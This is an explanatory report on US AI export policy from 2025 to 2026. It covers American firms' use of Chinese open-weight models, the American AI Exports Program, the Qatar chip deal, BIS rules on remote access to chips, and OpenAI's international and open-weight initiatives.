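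American companies also use Chinese models. Two Republican House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of New York and John Moolenaar of Michigan, spent seven months investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese models for customer support, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Airbnb's assistant, which runs on adapted Qwen models, handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). The chairmen found that companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models, and that America had no open-weight rival at the same price and quality.

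They compare this with Huawei, whose equipment American carriers kept buying after a House committee's warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the findings under a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted".

The comparison fits the difficulty of switching better than it fits Chinese control. The chairmen estimate that replacing a model can take months of work. But Airbnb runs its copies on servers in the United States, and neither it nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Beijing earns nothing from those copies and, as with any downloaded model, cannot take them back.

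Airbnb might have to pay for the next Qwen models or do without them. The chairmen write that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

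## What Washington and OpenAI have done to spread American AI

Altman asked the Senate for "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", with some constraints on exports. He said OpenAI would train its models in the United States and build data centres with partner countries to run them abroad.

The Trump administration has since moved roughly in that direction. It dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, set up a programme to promote American AI abroad and agreed to large chip sales in the Gulf, while tightening the rules on who may use the chips. This does not show that Altman persuaded anyone, because Trump had confirmed before the hearing that he would rescind the rule, and Cantwell's opening statement was closer to the later policy than Altman's answer was. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, she wanted American chips distributed very broadly, as long as partner countries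 kept them from China, let the United States verify this and opened their markets to American cloud companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule 18 months later and introduced new controls. Until then, the rule's worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS never enforced it.

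### The American AI Exports Program

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme, and the department announced one on the deadline, 21 October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The order seeks worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and "governance models", according to CyberScoop, whereas Altman's answer to Kim had been about chips and products.

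Commerce then asked the public questions including what belonged in the stack, which foreign markets mattered and who should form a consortium, meaning a group of companies that agree to sell their products together. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) set 28 November as the deadline for replies. In April 2026 the International Trade Administration, the department's export-promotion agency, published *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026).

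Each consortium had to offer a "full-stack" package with five parts: hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, security, and applications. Suppose Kenya's health ministry wanted software to help clinics read chest X-rays. A package might include servers to run the software, a system for collecting and labelling X-rays, a model trained on them, protection against hackers, and the program nurses use. The ministry could buy all five from one consortium instead of finding five suppliers and making their products work together.

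Commerce judged the proposals on compliance with the programme's requirements, potential to advance the order's goals, national security, and cybersecurity, according to Mondaq. A package that passes becomes "designated", and the government may then help sell it. American officials can introduce the companies to foreign governments and promote the package at official events. Commerce can also refer the companies to federal lenders and move their export licence applications up the queue.

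This help can include faster review of a licence application or a referral to a lender, but it does not guarantee a licence or a loan. In July 2026, Commerce said only that federal support "may include" advocacy, access to financing and quicker licensing. It had received 78 applications by then and had not yet chosen among them, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

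*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. By then the programme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, though what the companies were selling had not changed. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the term a later executive order told federal agencies to use instead of AI.

American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from what Commerce calls a "menu". A buyer still has to choose a package and sign a contract, and the companies may need an export licence before they can install any chips. The 33 designations are therefore offers, and they do not show how much American AI the programme has put to use abroad.

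A second phase opened for applications on 30 November. Companies can now seek help with a single deal without offering the whole stack. This suits the many buyers who already have some of the layers. For example, a hospital with a cloud contract may only want the application. But the change fits badly with Altman's prediction that the layers would become hard to separate.

### Whether the programme adds sales

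Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil criticised the programme in June 2026, while Commerce was still accepting applications. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, they argue that the administration must treat the programme as economic statecraft, not as a way of "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway".

The objection depends on what would have happened without the programme. If a company was already about to sell a system to a ministry in Warsaw, help from the American embassy with the paperwork saves the company some time but gains the United States no new customer. The programme achieves the order's purpose if the ministry was about to buy from a Chinese company and chooses the American one because of American financing. Both sales would look the same in a list of successes.

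The administration argues for AI exports on different grounds. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said that America's continued leadership depends on "our ability to export our AI to allies around the world", according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). The call for proposals adds the defensive aim of making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. That aim is easier to support than Altman's claim about leverage, because the United States benefits when a country avoids Chinese equipment even if Washington gains no influence over that country.

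Commerce's selection criteria do not settle the argument, because none of the four directly addresses whether a proposal would win a customer who would otherwise be lost. The criterion on a proposal's potential to advance the order's goals could cover this. Salesforce, an American business software company, is a difficult case. Its package combines its own cloud system, data management software and AI agents with models from Salesforce and other companies. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. It clearly knew how to sell to governments before Commerce selected its package, though federal help might still get it into countries where it has no customers.

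The criticism applies more strongly to the second phase, in which companies bring individual deals to the government, because a company with a deal has usually already found its buyer. The Commerce Department could answer part of the criticism by publishing, for each sale, which competitor the buyer was considering and what the federal help changed.

The administration also has a broader plan to help companies sell abroad. It intends to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026).

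### Chips for Qatar

The largest numbers come from agreements between governments. On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, to Qatar through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). That limit is somewhat higher than the total number of AI chips CoreWeave had at the end of 2024.

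Commerce will authorise up to 300,000 chips for Qatar, but that figure does not show how many have arrived. Up to 100,000 may go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The other 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. The deal includes rules on physical security, remote access and checking customers' identities, and BIS is to monitor whether Qatar and the companies follow them.

The split affects leverage because a cloud company can cut off a customer, but nobody can take back the chips QAI has bought. Two-thirds of the chips would stay under American management. This partly addresses Zvi's worry that Gulf states would use big data centres as leverage over Washington, although the buildings, power supply and local police are Qatari. It doesn't address his other objection, that chips sent to the Gulf don't go to American developers at home.

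### Renting what you may not buy

The United States already required a licence to send advanced chips to a company based in China, even if the chips were going to that company's data centre in another country. But a Chinese laboratory could still rent chips that a non-Chinese company owned outside China. If a Malaysian company bought several thousand Nvidia chips, for example, a laboratory in Beijing could pay to use them over the internet and train a model on them.

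The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this. An exporter now needs a licence to supply chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that the exporter knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company that is based in a country of concern or has a parent there. China is on the list, and BIS has added Macau. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator has to get the licence. Data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

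BIS will decide the applications case by case, so the rule does not ban every rental. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or suggests a pair of shoes, so a Chinese online shop can keep renting American chips in Singapore for that purpose.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to be diverted to someone else. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if they report what they are doing. So Microsoft can put chips in its own data centre in São Paulo without this licence, while a Brazilian company there needs one.

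The exemption should push customers in those five countries towards American cloud companies, which gives Washington a supply it can withdraw quickly but also gives their governments a reason to resent the arrangement. A Malaysian company waiting for a licence could complain of an unreliable supplier, as Smith did about the AI Diffusion Rule. The new requirement is much narrower than that rule because it covers only five countries and doesn't limit the number of chips. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials.

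BIS also warned that it might punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or a lower status under the export rules. This would use trade penalties to enforce export controls, which Cantwell had told the hearing "are not a trade strategy".

Another change requires some chip manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip they make for someone else is subject to the controls unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a licence. Without this rule, a designer that could not buy restricted chips might have had similar ones made in a third country.

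The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes, which is close to what Altman had asked for. According to the release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is odd because BIS is the office that handles export controls.

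### Sales to China and the Nvidia affair

Altman did not tell the senators whether China could buy American chips, and the government has changed its policy several times. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had made less powerful so it could be sold in China. That summer the administration agreed to allow sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent.

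The November 2026 rule still requires a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies, so Washington can allow or refuse individual sales. It now has similar control over large rentals. This is looser than a ban but far from getting the whole world to use the American stack.

The rule came out a few days after Jensen Huang quit as Nvidia's chief executive. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang. In its release, BIS attributes the rule to the growth of cloud computing, which had made restricted chips easier to use remotely, and does not mention Huang or Nvidia. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing, but remote access was a problem regardless.

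By 30 November Nvidia had reinstated Huang, and he was due to testify to Congress that week, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026). The affair is more clearly connected to the rule on remote access than to the policy on direct sales to China, where the licence requirement is older.

### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries the day before the hearing. A partner government would get help with data centres and a version of ChatGPT adapted to its country. In return, it would invest in Stargate, the $500 billion project to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. The first site is in Abilene, Texas, which Altman visited on the day of the announcement.

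The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, one of the countries that the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped. On 22 May 2025, two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, would build a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers, which would need about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

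In a wider agreement with Washington, the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Altman's prepared statement had described this exchange. It is hard to know how much of the investment is new, because MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, was already among Stargate's first backers in January 2025, before OpenAI for Countries existed.

The project fits Altman's division between training at home and inference abroad, as long as the operators use the site only for inference. The same chips can often do both, so the site itself wouldn't prevent training. American operation also gives OpenAI control over its models there. But the Emirati side would own a very large and expensive site, and a company that depends on it to serve customers in the region has reason to avoid a quarrel with Abu Dhabi.

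### The open-weight model

OpenAI kept Altman's promise to Budd on 5 August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets people modify them and use them commercially. The smaller one could run on a good laptop. Altman presented them as an open AI stack created in the United States and based on democratic values, combining language from his prepared statement and his answer to Kim.

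Chinese models still attracted developers after OpenAI released gpt-oss, and within a year they led Artificial Analysis' index of open-weight models. Developers in the United States and Kenya can build on gpt-oss, but OpenAI would have to keep releasing competitive models to retain them.

OpenAI has less to gain from open-weight models than Nvidia does. In July 2026, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter on open weights. James (2026) points out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign, and that none of the companies that did sells access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a free model, while a very good free model could replace a ChatGPT subscription.

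Later in August 2025, Altman told reporters that competition from Chinese open models had been a large factor in OpenAI's decision to release its own, according to CNBC. Otherwise, he said, much of the world would have built on the Chinese models. He also said he was worried about China and that asking which country was ahead was too simple, since China might be able to build inference capacity faster. He was more doubtful about export controls than he had been in his Senate testimony. His instinct was that they did not work, because a government might restrict the wrong thing and the other side could build its own factories or find a way around the controls.
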